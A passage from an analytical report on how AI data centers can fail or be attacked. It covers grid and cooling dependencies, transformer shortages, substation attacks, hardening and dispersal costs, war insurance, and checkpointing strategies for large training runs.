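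A strike could also expose weights. Firefighters, builders and repair crews need to enter a damaged data center, often before its locks, cameras and access records work again. Even when Amazon says it can't restore customers' data, a specialist with months to work may still be able to read some of the damaged drives. Encryption protects those drives as long as the key was not stored beside them, but the owner still has to account for each one before the rubble leaves the site.

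## Power and cooling as points of failure

An undamaged data center still stops if it loses its electricity or its cooling. Batteries and generators usually keep it running through short failures. A longer failure lasts until someone repairs or replaces the broken equipment, and a new large transformer takes more than two years to arrive. Large data centers can also endanger the grid that supplies them by disconnecting abruptly, as groups of them in Northern Virginia have done three times since 2024.

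### From the grid to the chip

Long-distance power lines run at very high voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat. For a given amount of power, doubling the voltage halves the current, which cuts the loss by three-quarters because the loss is proportional to the square of the current. At a substation near the campus, transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, then divides the power among the buildings and cuts off any part that develops a fault.

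Losing one power line rarely stops a site, because grid operators normally plan for any single line to fail and the power takes another path. If a substation fails, everything it feeds that has no other supply loses power. If a campus needs all ten of its transformers and one fails, it may have to switch off a tenth of its computers.

When the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over instantly. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the common types: central battery units of 2–5 megawatts, small batteries in each rack, and spinning flywheels that supply power while a diesel engine starts. Batteries need to last only until the generators are running, so owners usually buy minutes of storage. If the UPS fails too, the chips lose power at once and the training run has to restart from a checkpoint.

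Generators run until they are out of fuel, unless firefighters have to switch them off, as in the Gulf strikes. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 1,000-megawatt campus running on diesel generators would burn about 6 million liters a day, or 200 tanker loads. An owner might reasonably back up only storage, networks and cooling pumps, and let the training chips lose power.

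### From the chip to the outdoors

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes 4.2 kilojoules. Suppose a rack uses 120 kilowatts and holds 30 liters of water-based coolant. If the pump stops, the coolant warms by about 1°C every second, and the chips have to slow down or switch off within a minute or so.

If the pumps keep running but the outdoor cooling equipment fails, the whole loop warms up. A 1-megawatt hall with 10 cubic meters of water in its pipes and tanks would warm by 10°C in seven minutes. Tanks of chilled water can add time, but not much at the largest sites. To cool a 1,000-megawatt site for an hour with the same 10°C rise, the tanks would need to hold about 86,000 cubic meters, or 34 Olympic swimming pools.

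Pumps and fans therefore need backup power as much as the chips do. A site whose batteries supply only the computers can overheat while the chips are still running. Owners can keep spare pumps and fans on site and fit them within hours or days. A large chiller may take months to arrive, but a site normally has many, so losing one only reduces the number of chips the site can run.

Some sites release their heat by evaporating water, so they depend on the water supply. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that got rid of 1,000 megawatts this way would need about 36,000 cubic meters a day. A broken water main could shut down the site once its tanks ran dry. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, avoid this dependence but use more electricity, especially in hot weather.

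### More than two years for a transformer

Over four years, the wait for a transformer in the United States has grown from about six months to more than two years, according to a Johns Hopkins University study covered by Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites figures from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie that put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers, 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, and 44 weeks for switchgear.

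Some buyers wait much longer than average. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, cited waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). PwC analysts put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

Patrick Tarver, a broker, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage of transformers and that he could deliver a substation unit 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar suppliers. Tarver earns a commission on such sales, and the magazine found his claim hard to check. Even 12 months is a long time for a data center to wait.

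Most large transformers are slow to build because manufacturers design them for a particular place. They are also slow to move because a large unit weighs 100 to 400 tons and the United States has only about 10 railcars that can carry the heaviest, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. American factories met just 20% of US demand for large power transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. Tuddenham reports that only one American mill makes the special steel for transformer cores.

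The Johns Hopkins researchers expect a 15% shortfall of transformers by 2030 if electricity demand stays high, and about 25% if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. If demand grows modestly, they expect supply to keep up. Yury Dvorkin, who led the study, said in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that utilities have to outbid data center developers who can pay extra for speed. After an attack, a wealthy AI company might therefore get a replacement transformer before the local utility does.

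All these figures are for new orders, and a company with a spare can recover much faster. Suppose a campus needs ten transformers and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. With an eleventh already installed, the campus runs short only if at least two fail, which has about a 0.5% chance. Even at $10 million, a spare costs far less than a year's delay at a gigawatt campus, which would cost $5 billion or more under the Carnegie Endowment's model. But a fire or an attack could destroy several transformers in the same yard, so the spare is safer somewhere else. More standardized designs, which the Johns Hopkins researchers recommend, would let several sites share spares.

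### Attacks on the grid

People vandalize or shoot at American power facilities dozens of times a year, according to WHQR (2022), a North Carolina radio station. The table compares three of the most serious attacks on power equipment in the United States and Germany.

| Attack | Customers without power | Time to restore power | Time to repair equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, Apr. 2013 | None | No outage | About a month |
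| Moore County, North Carolina, Dec. 2022 | Up to 45,000 | Four days | Four days |
| Berlin, Jan. 2026 | 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours | Months |

Gunfire at the Metcalf substation damaged 17 transformers, Security Magazine reports, and investigators never identified the attackers. The damage came to $15 million, but nobody lost power because the utility could route electricity around the substation. In Moore County, Duke Energy said the damage to two substations was too severe to reroute power. Three days later, about 35,000 customers still had no power, according to E&E News' *N.C. substation attack exposes grid risks*. Duke finished repairing or replacing the equipment on the fourth day, U.S. Congress (2023) records, far sooner than any factory could have supplied a new large transformer.

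The Berlin arson disabled several lines at once. After nearly 62 hours, 27,200 households, or 60% of those affected, were still without power, according to the city government's reply to Brousek (2026) in *Krisenmanagement des Senats bei Stromausfall II*. In *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026), the grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, called it the city's longest outage since the Second World War. The operator restored supply through temporary lines and expected the permanent repair to take months (Stromnetz Berlin, *After an arson attack on the power grid*, 2026). Hospitals in the area kept treating patients on emergency generators and, later, temporary grid connections.

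An attacker can cause a large power outage even if disrupting the grid isn't the goal. On Christmas Day 2022, damage to four substations near Tacoma, Washington, cut power to about 30,000 customers. *Electric Grid Physical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes the damage as part of an alleged burglary scheme.

These cases suggest that the number of alternative routes for power matters more to customers than the amount of damage. A utility may be able to route 100 megawatts around a broken substation to a town, but the remaining lines are much less likely to have the 1,000 megawatts that one of the largest AI campuses would need.

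NERC has had a physical security standard for important substations since 2014. It requires owners of equipment at 500 kilovolts or more, and of some substations between 200 and 499 kilovolts, to assess the risks and carry out security plans, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). E&E News reports that the Moore County substations fell outside the standard. A substation that serves one data center might also fall outside it if losing the substation would not threaten the wider grid, even though the data center would stop.

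### How data centers endanger the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment reconnected the line several times, as it should, because many faults clear by themselves, but this fault persisted. According to NERC, the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, to 25–40% of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

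The data centers switched to their batteries to protect their computers; the utility had not disconnected any of them. Many would have returned to the grid almost immediately, but some had a control that typically moves the building onto backup power after three voltage dips in a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. The total reached about 1,500 megawatts, from 60 data centers according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*.

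A grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. When a large amount of demand vanishes, the generators speed up, which raises the current's frequency above the normal 60 hertz. The voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect. In the 2024 event, the frequency reached 60.047 hertz and the voltage rose 7% above normal. NERC found that neither rise was dangerous, although Data Center Dynamics presents the event as a near-blackout. NERC was more worried about what would happen as data centers grew.

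The second large event, in February 2025, was about the same size. The third, on July 22, 2026, was two and a half times as large. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows demand across the region run by the grid operator PJM falling by nearly 4% in about a minute. The first data centers to leave the grid removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. That raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to drop off. (The two add up to more than PJM's total of about 3,800 megawatts, perhaps because some of the first group had already returned.) Operators rebalanced the grid within nine minutes, and the data centers were back within half an hour.

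Each building's settings suit that building, but they are similar enough that one ordinary fault can trigger many of them at once. PJM compares this with wind and solar farms, whose equipment once disconnected too readily for the same reason.

AI training can also strain the grid while a site stays connected. Because the chips in a training run work in sync, the whole site's demand can jump when they calculate and fall when they wait for data. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that such swings can "cause physical damage" to the grid, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

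### What regulators have required since

NERC first recommended ways for grid companies to handle large customers, then found that most lacked adequate procedures. On May 4, 2026, it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". Grid companies should test data centers when they connect, find out their protection settings and study how to keep them from disconnecting after ordinary faults, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026).

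The alert was for grid companies because NERC's standards did not yet apply to data centers. On July 16, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. The draft passed its final ballot in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more with connections of at least 100 kilovolts, which includes all the largest AI campuses. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

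NERC's first standards will not specify how deep or how long a voltage dip a data center must tolerate without disconnecting from the grid. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027. Texas is ahead on this. According to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), the first sites that meet its rule were about to open in November 2026. Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, argues that the rule protects the grid without slowing construction, but this can't be known until those sites have been through a few real faults.

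### Gas, batteries and second connections

A gas power plant on the campus removes the site's dependence on long-distance power lines and may let it open before it gets a full grid connection, but it makes the site dependent on gas. A site with five turbines and one pipeline has a minimum cut of one, because losing the pipeline stops all five. Gas is also harder to store on site than diesel. The pipeline's compressors may run on grid electricity, in which case a blackout could stop the plant.

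A site with no grid connection must also balance its own supply and demand. Suppose it needs 1,000 megawatts and runs five turbines at 200 megawatts each. If one fails, the site loses a fifth of its power, and each of the other four must raise its output to 250 megawatts within seconds or some computers will have to shut down. On PJM's grid, the same failure would have removed about 0.2% of the power in use on the morning of the 2026 event.

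The equipment shortage also affects on-site power plants. They generally need transformers, and there is a separate queue for turbines. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

Batteries can cover brief faults, smooth the swings in a training run's power demand and give operators time to save a checkpoint, but they are too expensive for long outages. At an illustrative $150 per kilowatt-hour, four hours of storage for 1,000 megawatts would cost $600 million. Enough storage to last through an outage like Berlin's would cost about $15 billion, nearly half the price of the Abilene campus. Large batteries can also catch fire, as in Daejeon, so they are safer well away from the computers.

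A second grid connection protects against the loss of one line or substation. If each connection is down for 10 hours a year and the failures are independent, both are down together for about 40 seconds a year on average. If a tenth of the failures hit both connections, that rises to about an hour. The connections should therefore come from different substations over different routes, because one fire can disable several lines, as happened in Berlin. Even then, a regional blackout would cut off both.

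A grid connection combined with on-site gas generators protects against more kinds of failure than either alone, provided the gas pipeline keeps working during a blackout. The combination is expensive because the owner pays for nearly twice the power supply the site needs. It may be worthwhile for a site that serves users around the clock and cannot redirect them to another site. Training can usually be paused for a few hours, so the owner of a training site may benefit more from a spare transformer and enough battery power to shut down safely.

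## Hardening, dispersing and defending data centers

Spare transformers and batteries are of little use if an attacker destroys the halls they supply. An owner can strengthen a data center, split it up, hide it, build it somewhere safer or ask a government to defend it. Fences, guards and distance are cheap and stop most of the people likely to attack one in peacetime. Protection against a state's missiles can cost billions of dollars and delay a site by a year or more, and it may still fail.

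| Measure | Helps against | Little help against | Cost or delay | Who may operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, barriers, guards | Intruders, vehicle bombs | Drones, missiles | Land and staff | The owner |
| Reinforced halls | Debris, small drones | Heavy missiles | Varies with thickness | The owner |
| Underground halls | Most drones, many missiles | Loss of power, cooling or access | About twice the building cost; over three years to build | The owner |
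| Separated buildings | Fire, a single hit | Repeated strikes, shared utilities | More land, cable and staff | The owner |
| Concealment | Poorly informed attackers | Satellites | Cheap for an office, impractical for a campus | The owner |
| Drone detection | Surprise | Anything nobody can then stop | Sensors and staff | The owner, within radio and privacy law |
| Drone interception | A few drones | Large waves, missiles | Equipment and trained crews | In the US, federal agencies and trained police |
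| Air defense | Drones and missiles | Very large attacks | Up to millions of dollars per shot | Armed forces |
| Distance from hostile states | Short-range weapons | Sabotage, long-range missiles | Fewer sites to choose from | The owner |

### Barriers, concrete and bunkers

Cloud companies design their physical security mainly to keep out intruders, according to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, lists the usual measures as blast-proof windows, strong doors, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers. A security consultant told Jones that owners had long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives but that missiles had "not been the top priority".

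Distance protects well against a car bomb. As a rule of thumb, a bomb twice as far from a wall must be eight times as large to produce the same peak pressure. A campus in open country can keep vehicles well away with a fence and a gate, which cost very little compared with the chips. A data center in a city may stand beside the street and need stronger walls instead.

A thick roof can stop debris and may keep a small drone's explosion away from the servers, but it can't enclose everything a site needs. Halls inside a mountain still have to release their heat outdoors, so much of the cooling equipment stays in the open air. An attack on that equipment may therefore shut down an underground site for months without reaching the chips. The owner would still have the chips, which are usually the most expensive part and, for a company under sanctions, the hardest to replace.

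Larry Hall, who owns a bunker real estate firm in Kansas, told Jones that an underground, nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the price of building above ground. He gave no figure for a gigawatt site. If such a site needed 3 million square feet of data halls, the extra $1,000 per square foot would come to $3 billion, not counting any special equipment for power and cooling.

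Hall expects an underground data center to take over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. That delay could cost more than the concrete, at $5 billion or more a year for a gigawatt campus. Using an old bunker might be quicker and cheaper. Hall's firm priced one at $45 million for 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot. However, few old bunkers have the space or power supply for a training campus.

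### Hardened telephone buildings

Telephone companies tried much of this during the Cold War. AT&T, which ran most of the American long-distance network, built underground cable stations and windowless concrete switching centers that could keep working after a nuclear explosion some distance away. These sites had generators, filtered air and enough supplies for the staff to stay inside for weeks.

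The walls of these buildings were never tested by a nuclear attack, but a power failure knocked out phone service at one of them. On September 17, 1991, AT&T switched its tower on Thomas Street in Manhattan to the building's own generators to relieve the city's grid on a hot day. The equipment that fed the generators' current to the telephone switches failed, and the building ran on batteries for about six hours until they died. Nobody responded to the alarms in time, partly because the technicians were away at a training class on alarm systems. The failure blocked about 5 million calls and disrupted air traffic control across the Northeast.

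The attacks of September 11, 2001 more directly tested Verizon's 1926 telephone building on West Street, next to the World Trade Center. The collapsing towers drove steel beams into it, but its heavy masonry and steel frame stayed up. Water from broken mains flooded the basement cable vault, the power failed, and hundreds of thousands of phone lines went dead. Workers ran temporary cables out of the windows. Some financial firms that had paid for two separate connections then discovered that both passed through this building.

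A data center a few blocks away, on Broadway, escaped serious damage but lost grid power. Its generators kept it running at first, then failed for a time later that week, while security cordons made it hard to bring in fuel and repair crews.

Access was also a problem in Nashville in 2020. The AT&T building's walls survived the bomb, but the fire flared up again and forced repair crews out. They later had to pump out water and drill holes through the damaged structure to connect power to the equipment. In each of these cases the building stayed standing, but the telephone companies lost service because of problems with power, water and access, which are cheaper to improve than walls. Owners can keep generators and switchgear above flood level, store more fuel, fit an external connection for a mobile generator, and agree with the police beforehand on who may enter a cordon.

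Companies have since put data centers in several old bunkers. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof has run one since 2008 in a former civil defense shelter under about 30 meters of Stockholm granite. At Traben-Trarbach in Germany, a group hosted criminal websites from a former military bunker until police raided it in 2019. The police arrested the managers at a nearby restaurant and took away servers, so the raid did not test the bunker's walls. Neither site has faced a military attack, and both are far smaller than an AI campus.

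### Who may stop a drone

An American data center owner can usually use cameras and radar to watch for drones but may not jam them or shoot them down, because federal law protects radio signals and treats a drone as an aircraft. Until recently, only a few federal departments could do either. The SAFER SKIES Act extended that power to state and local police and prison authorities who complete federal training, and they may use it to protect critical infrastructure.

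By July 2026, only 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies had staff with the FBI's counter-drone training. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that the FBI trains everyone at a single center in Alabama. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that 29 governors from both parties have asked for more training.

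Regulators have moved faster on equipment. The Federal Communications Commission has let manufacturers sell listed counter-drone devices to police before the usual approval and has temporarily allowed police to use the radio frequencies they need, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). In November, federal agencies set up a joint process for choosing and deploying such devices without endangering aircraft, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

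*FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposed process for limiting drone flights near certain fixed sites. An attacker would ignore the limits, but with fewer lawful drones nearby, guards could more easily spot a suspicious one. They would still have very little time to respond, because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers five kilometers in three minutes. Trained police are therefore useful only if they are already at the site.

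### Air defense

A data center's owner depends on the armed forces to defend it against a military attack. Suppose a defense has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independent of the others. If three drones attack, the chance of stopping them all is about 73%. If 20 attack, the chance falls to 12%, and on average two get through. Cost also favors the attacker. Iran's Shahed drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Guns and interceptor drones are much cheaper than Patriots, but most can't stop a ballistic missile.

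Jesse Marks, an analyst whom Jones quotes, argues that AI sites are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. Governments could extend the same protection to data centers. This is reasonable where a data center is near a refinery that already has a missile-defense battery. Elsewhere, a government would have to buy another battery or move one from another site, and if it is short of interceptors, it may prefer to protect the plants that supply drinking water.

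### Hiding, spreading out and moving away

A large data center campus is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds such sites in satellite images, and a hostile state has spies as well as better satellites. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the Stargate UAE site. A small backup site in an ordinary office is much easier to keep secret, since it needs little power and no unusual equipment.

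Separating the buildings on one campus limits the damage from a fire or a single drone. It doesn't help much if all the buildings share one substation, or if an enemy can come back the next night. Sites hundreds of kilometers apart also protect against a local blackout or flood, but Ukraine's strikes on three Yandex data centers in four days showed that a persistent enemy can reach them too.

Moving a data center far from hostile states protects it from their short-range weapons, but saboteurs can still bring weapons close. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases thousands of kilometers from the front. Moving away from an enemy may also expose a data center to other dangers, such as severe weather. In the United States, 64% of the data center capacity under construction in 2026 is outside traditional hubs such as Northern Virginia, according to figures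 from the insurer FM, and many of the new places have more tornadoes and hail. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) reports these figures and cites research by the broker Howden, which found that 20 locations accounted for about 80% of the American data center floor space struck by severe tornadoes and hailstorms in the past decade.

A country can also move its computing abroad. The Atlantic Council (2026) points out that Ukraine's government data abroad is out of reach of strikes on Kyiv but depends on network links that Russia could attack. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that copying data to another region is the cheapest way to protect it. Copying the data does not protect the chips at the original site.

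### The UAE's new plans

The UAE is now considering most of these measures. In 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus of about 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources, reports that the project will probably become a network of data centers across the country.

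The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, should continue at its original site with some added protection. Officials are considering underground halls for other parts of the project, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. One source also expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

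Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan for splitting up the data center or how much the split would add to the cost, although *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) presents the change as settled. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details. OpenAI said it was making good progress, but *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still had not signed a lease for the one-fifth of the campus it was expected to use.

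Investors have not abandoned the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that it is misguided to declare the region's AI ambitions over. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) predicted that businesses would store data in more places, which would benefit Europe, and that the UAE would look for sites abroad. Amazon has since promised up to 50 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Amazon's 50 megawatts is 1% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, so these projects are stronger evidence of continued interest in the region than of willingness to risk a frontier training site there.

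### Insurance

Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Before the Iran war, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year. By April 2026 it cost $5 million, according to an executive at the insurance broker Aon cited in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). The most cover an owner could buy for a single property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, which is 0.3% of the price of Stargate UAE's first phase.

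Large campuses are hard to insure even in peaceful countries, because one event could cost more than insurers can pay. Up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026). Developers now face skeptical insurers as well as hardware shortages and slow permits, according to *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026). *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (Delpuech, 2026) also describes the campuses as a growth opportunity for the insurance industry, so more cover may become available. But a payout can't recover a lost training run or shorten the owner's wait for transformers.

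### When protection pays for itself

Suppose a 1-gigawatt campus costs $30 billion and would take two years to rebuild. If each lost year costs $5 billion, as in the Carnegie Endowment's model, losing the campus would cost about $40 billion.

Hardening that adds 10% to the price costs $3 billion, or $300 million a year over ten years, ignoring interest. Splitting the campus into three equal sites might require $1 billion for extra buildings, substations and spare equipment, plus $200 million a year for additional staff, guards and fiber links. That also comes to $300 million a year. A measure with a yearly cost C that avoids a fraction s of the loss pays for itself when the yearly probability of losing the unprotected campus is above

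p = C / (s × $40 billion)

| Option | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening that always works | $300 million | 100% | 0.75% a year |
| Hardening that works half the time | $300 million | 50% | 1.5% |
| The same, but the site opens a year late | $800 million | 50% | 4% |
| Hardening that works a tenth of the time | $300 million | 10% | 7.5% |
| Three sites, and the attacker destroys one | $300 million | 67% | 1.1% |
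| The same, but training is 5% less productive | $550 million | 67% | 2.1% |
| Three sites, and half of attacks destroy all three | $300 million | 33% | 2.3% |

War-risk insurance premiums in the Gulf, which rose from 0.25% of the insured sum a year to 5%, give a rough idea of the actual risk. A premium also covers smaller damage and the insurer's profit, so it doesn't equal the probability of total loss, and scarce cover pushed up the price in April. At a yearly risk of 0.25%, nothing in the table would pay for itself, but at 5% everything would except hardening that rarely works. An owner in Texas therefore has little financial reason to put chips underground, while an owner in Abu Dhabi may have a good one.

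The case for splitting depends on how many sites the attacker can hit. If the attacker can carry out only one successful attack, having three sites reduces the loss by two-thirds. But if each of the three sites has the same probability p of being lost as the single campus would have had, the expected loss is 3 × p × $13.3 billion, or about $40 billion × p, the same as for the single campus. Splitting would then only make it less likely that the owner loses everything at once. That may still be worth paying for if the owner could survive losing one site but not all three.

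These figures also leave out losses to customers. A government that counts those losses may reasonably want more protection than the owner would buy.

### Determined states and weaker attackers

Skeptics of hardening object that no private site can withstand a determined state, which can always use a bigger weapon or send more of them. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the related point that technology companies have good security teams but no armies or air defenses. Even military sites were damaged in the Iran war, where more than 115 drone or missile strikes damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment, according to an Associated Press analysis cited by Newsweek. The analysis shows that some attacks get past air defenses, but it omits the strikes that defenders stopped, so it doesn't show what share got through.

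Most attackers are much weaker than foreign states. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) judges that a physical attack on a data center in the United States is more likely to come from Americans than from a foreign state. Barriers and guards can stop many of these weaker attackers, though some may choose an easier target. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. Protecting only the campus leaves staff, local officials and distant substations exposed.

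States have limited arsenals too. A missile that Iran fires at a data center can't be used against an air base, and a strong roof may force Iran to use a missile where a cheap drone would have been enough. The objection still holds for a site within easy reach of a hostile state at war, where extra concrete may achieve little without air defense. But it's a poor reason to skip the cheaper measures at a site in the American interior.

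### Legal status and proposals

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, each with a lead federal agency, but data centers are not a sector of their own. According to American Security Project, this leaves no federal agency responsible for studying new risks to data centers or leading the response to an attack. Federal law also doesn't generally require background checks for data center staff. American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a similar proposal from August for the whole AI industry.

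Designation would give companies a government contact and could lead to minimum standards and mandatory reporting of attacks. It would not by itself pay for stronger buildings. The American Security Project estimates that data centers need an additional $2 billion for physical and cyber defenses by 2030, but it takes the figure from a real estate broker's cost guide. That figure looks far too low for serious hardening, since adding 10% to the cost of a single $30 billion campus would take $3 billion.

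No legal framework defines what the US government owes to American-linked data centers abroad. CSIS wants Washington to declare that it would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. It also proposes giving those companies faster and fuller intelligence, and considering government insurance where private cover excludes war. Congress set a precedent for such insurance in 2002, when it agreed to share large terrorism losses after insurers began to withdraw their cover. A similar program for data centers should probably require some hardening, because owners would otherwise have less reason to pay for it themselves.

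The Council on Foreign Relations blames data centers' vulnerability on their size, fixed locations and tightly integrated systems, and argues that no American cloud company can reasonably promise Gulf customers that the disruption won't happen again. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) calls on governments to put geographic dispersion first. Dispersion addresses the problems of size and fixed location but not necessarily tight integration, because separate sites that rely on the same control software can still fail together.

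The law of war adds another reason to separate military and civilian data centers. A civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Governments must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asks in *Clouds of war* whether these include keeping the two kinds of data center physically apart. The UAE's idea of putting military data inside mountains would partly achieve this. Separation would make it harder for an enemy to justify striking the civilian sites, but CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would care about the distinction.

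## Keeping weights and training runs through the loss of a site

Training software saves copies of a model often, because on the largest runs something breaks several times an hour. But many of those copies stay at the site, so a fire or attack that destroys the site could destroy them too.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, and rare ones waste work when something breaks. Suppose training pauses for δ minutes at each save, the software saves every T minutes, and a failure happens every M minutes on average. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so failures waste a further T/2M. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

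T ≈ √(2δM)

Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule, after a 1974 paper by John Young and a 2006 refinement by John Daly. With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 5% of the time.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same rule from the number of failures per day and reports a save every 48 minutes. That interval would be best if a save took one minute and a failure occurred every 19 hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the rule with records from a run on 504 graphics processors (GPUs). The run lost an average of 0.98 hours per abnormal stop, close to half of the 2.2-hour interval it used in one stage. Losses varied widely because operators who stopped the run on purpose did so just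 after a save, while some unexpected failures lost two or three hours.

Newer software pauses training only long enough to copy the state into memory, then writes it to storage in the background. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), the full save takes several minutes but the pause typically lasts seconds. With a five-second pause and a failure every three hours, the best interval between saves drops to about five and a half minutes, and total waste falls from 10.5% to 3%.

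### Failures on the largest runs

The best-known public record of interruptions to a training run comes from Meta's Llama 3 and is now dated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant intervention by staff only three times.

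*SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs. The 504-GPU run went 56.2 hours between failures, which scales to one failure every 17 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, while the Llama 3 rate scales to one every 30 minutes. Some of that difference may come from the machines themselves, since *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one Meta cluster and 2.34 in another.

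*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's figure for a run of that size as one failure every 18 minutes. At that rate, if each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is six minutes, and saving and repeated work would still waste about a third of the time. Restarting adds to the loss because the software has to find replacement chips, rebuild the connections among all the chips and reload the model, which took Meta up to 10 minutes. Losing 10 minutes out of every 18 would leave 44% of the time for training.

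Meta divided the chips into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its replica stops and the others continue. Once repaired, the replica copies the current state directly from a healthy one. While copying, it contributes a correction of zero, so every replica finishes the step with the same weights. On about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to three and raised useful time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues concluded that the method did not significantly harm the finished model, but they extrapolated this from tests on 256 GPUs.

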